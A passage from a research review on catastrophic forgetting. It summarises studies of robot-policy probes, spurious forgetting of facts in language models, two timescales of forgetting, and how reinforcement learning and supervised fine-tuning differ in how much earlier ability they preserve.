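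Ruiz and colleagues tested whether useful information remained by training linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it had to move. Probes trained on original scenes did very badly on altered ones, but probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the information. They conclude that the information is probably misaligned rather than lost. But this compares two kinds of scene at the same point in training, so it doesn't directly show how training on later tasks changed the features. The study also covers only one model, one training run and one replay method, and it doesn't require the model to choose among a growing set of classes.

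### Language models: erased or harder to elicit?

When fine-tuning makes a language model lose an ability, the ability often remains recoverable for some time. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about invented people, then trained it on new people. Its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Even at the end of this training, brief retraining on half of the old questions raised accuracy on the other half to 96%. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced this kind of loss to a shift that moves the representations of all old facts in the same direction. The shift stops the model from recalling the facts but preserves the differences between their representations. Removing a single direction from each weight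 update restored most of the old facts in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Slower changes specific to each fact caused lasting losses. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed both stages in a model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated later. Retraining restored French immediately if it began before this deterioration, but relearning was much weaker afterwards.

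How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on given answers, even when both reached the same performance on the new task. Forgetting closely tracked how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. In a small image experiment, supervised labels chosen to minimise this change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, one supervised model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a science test outside its training subject. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, showed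 that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, because the answers a model learns from change as the model changes. They collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained new copies of the model on them, in either the original order or a shuffled one. For a Llama model learning to program, average performance ended 12.4 points below the best level reached on each problem with the original order, and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 71.2% of problems after training in the original order and 77.6% after training in the shuffled order, so some of the lost solutions had become hard to elicit even with many tries. Replaying earlier successes reduced the losses.
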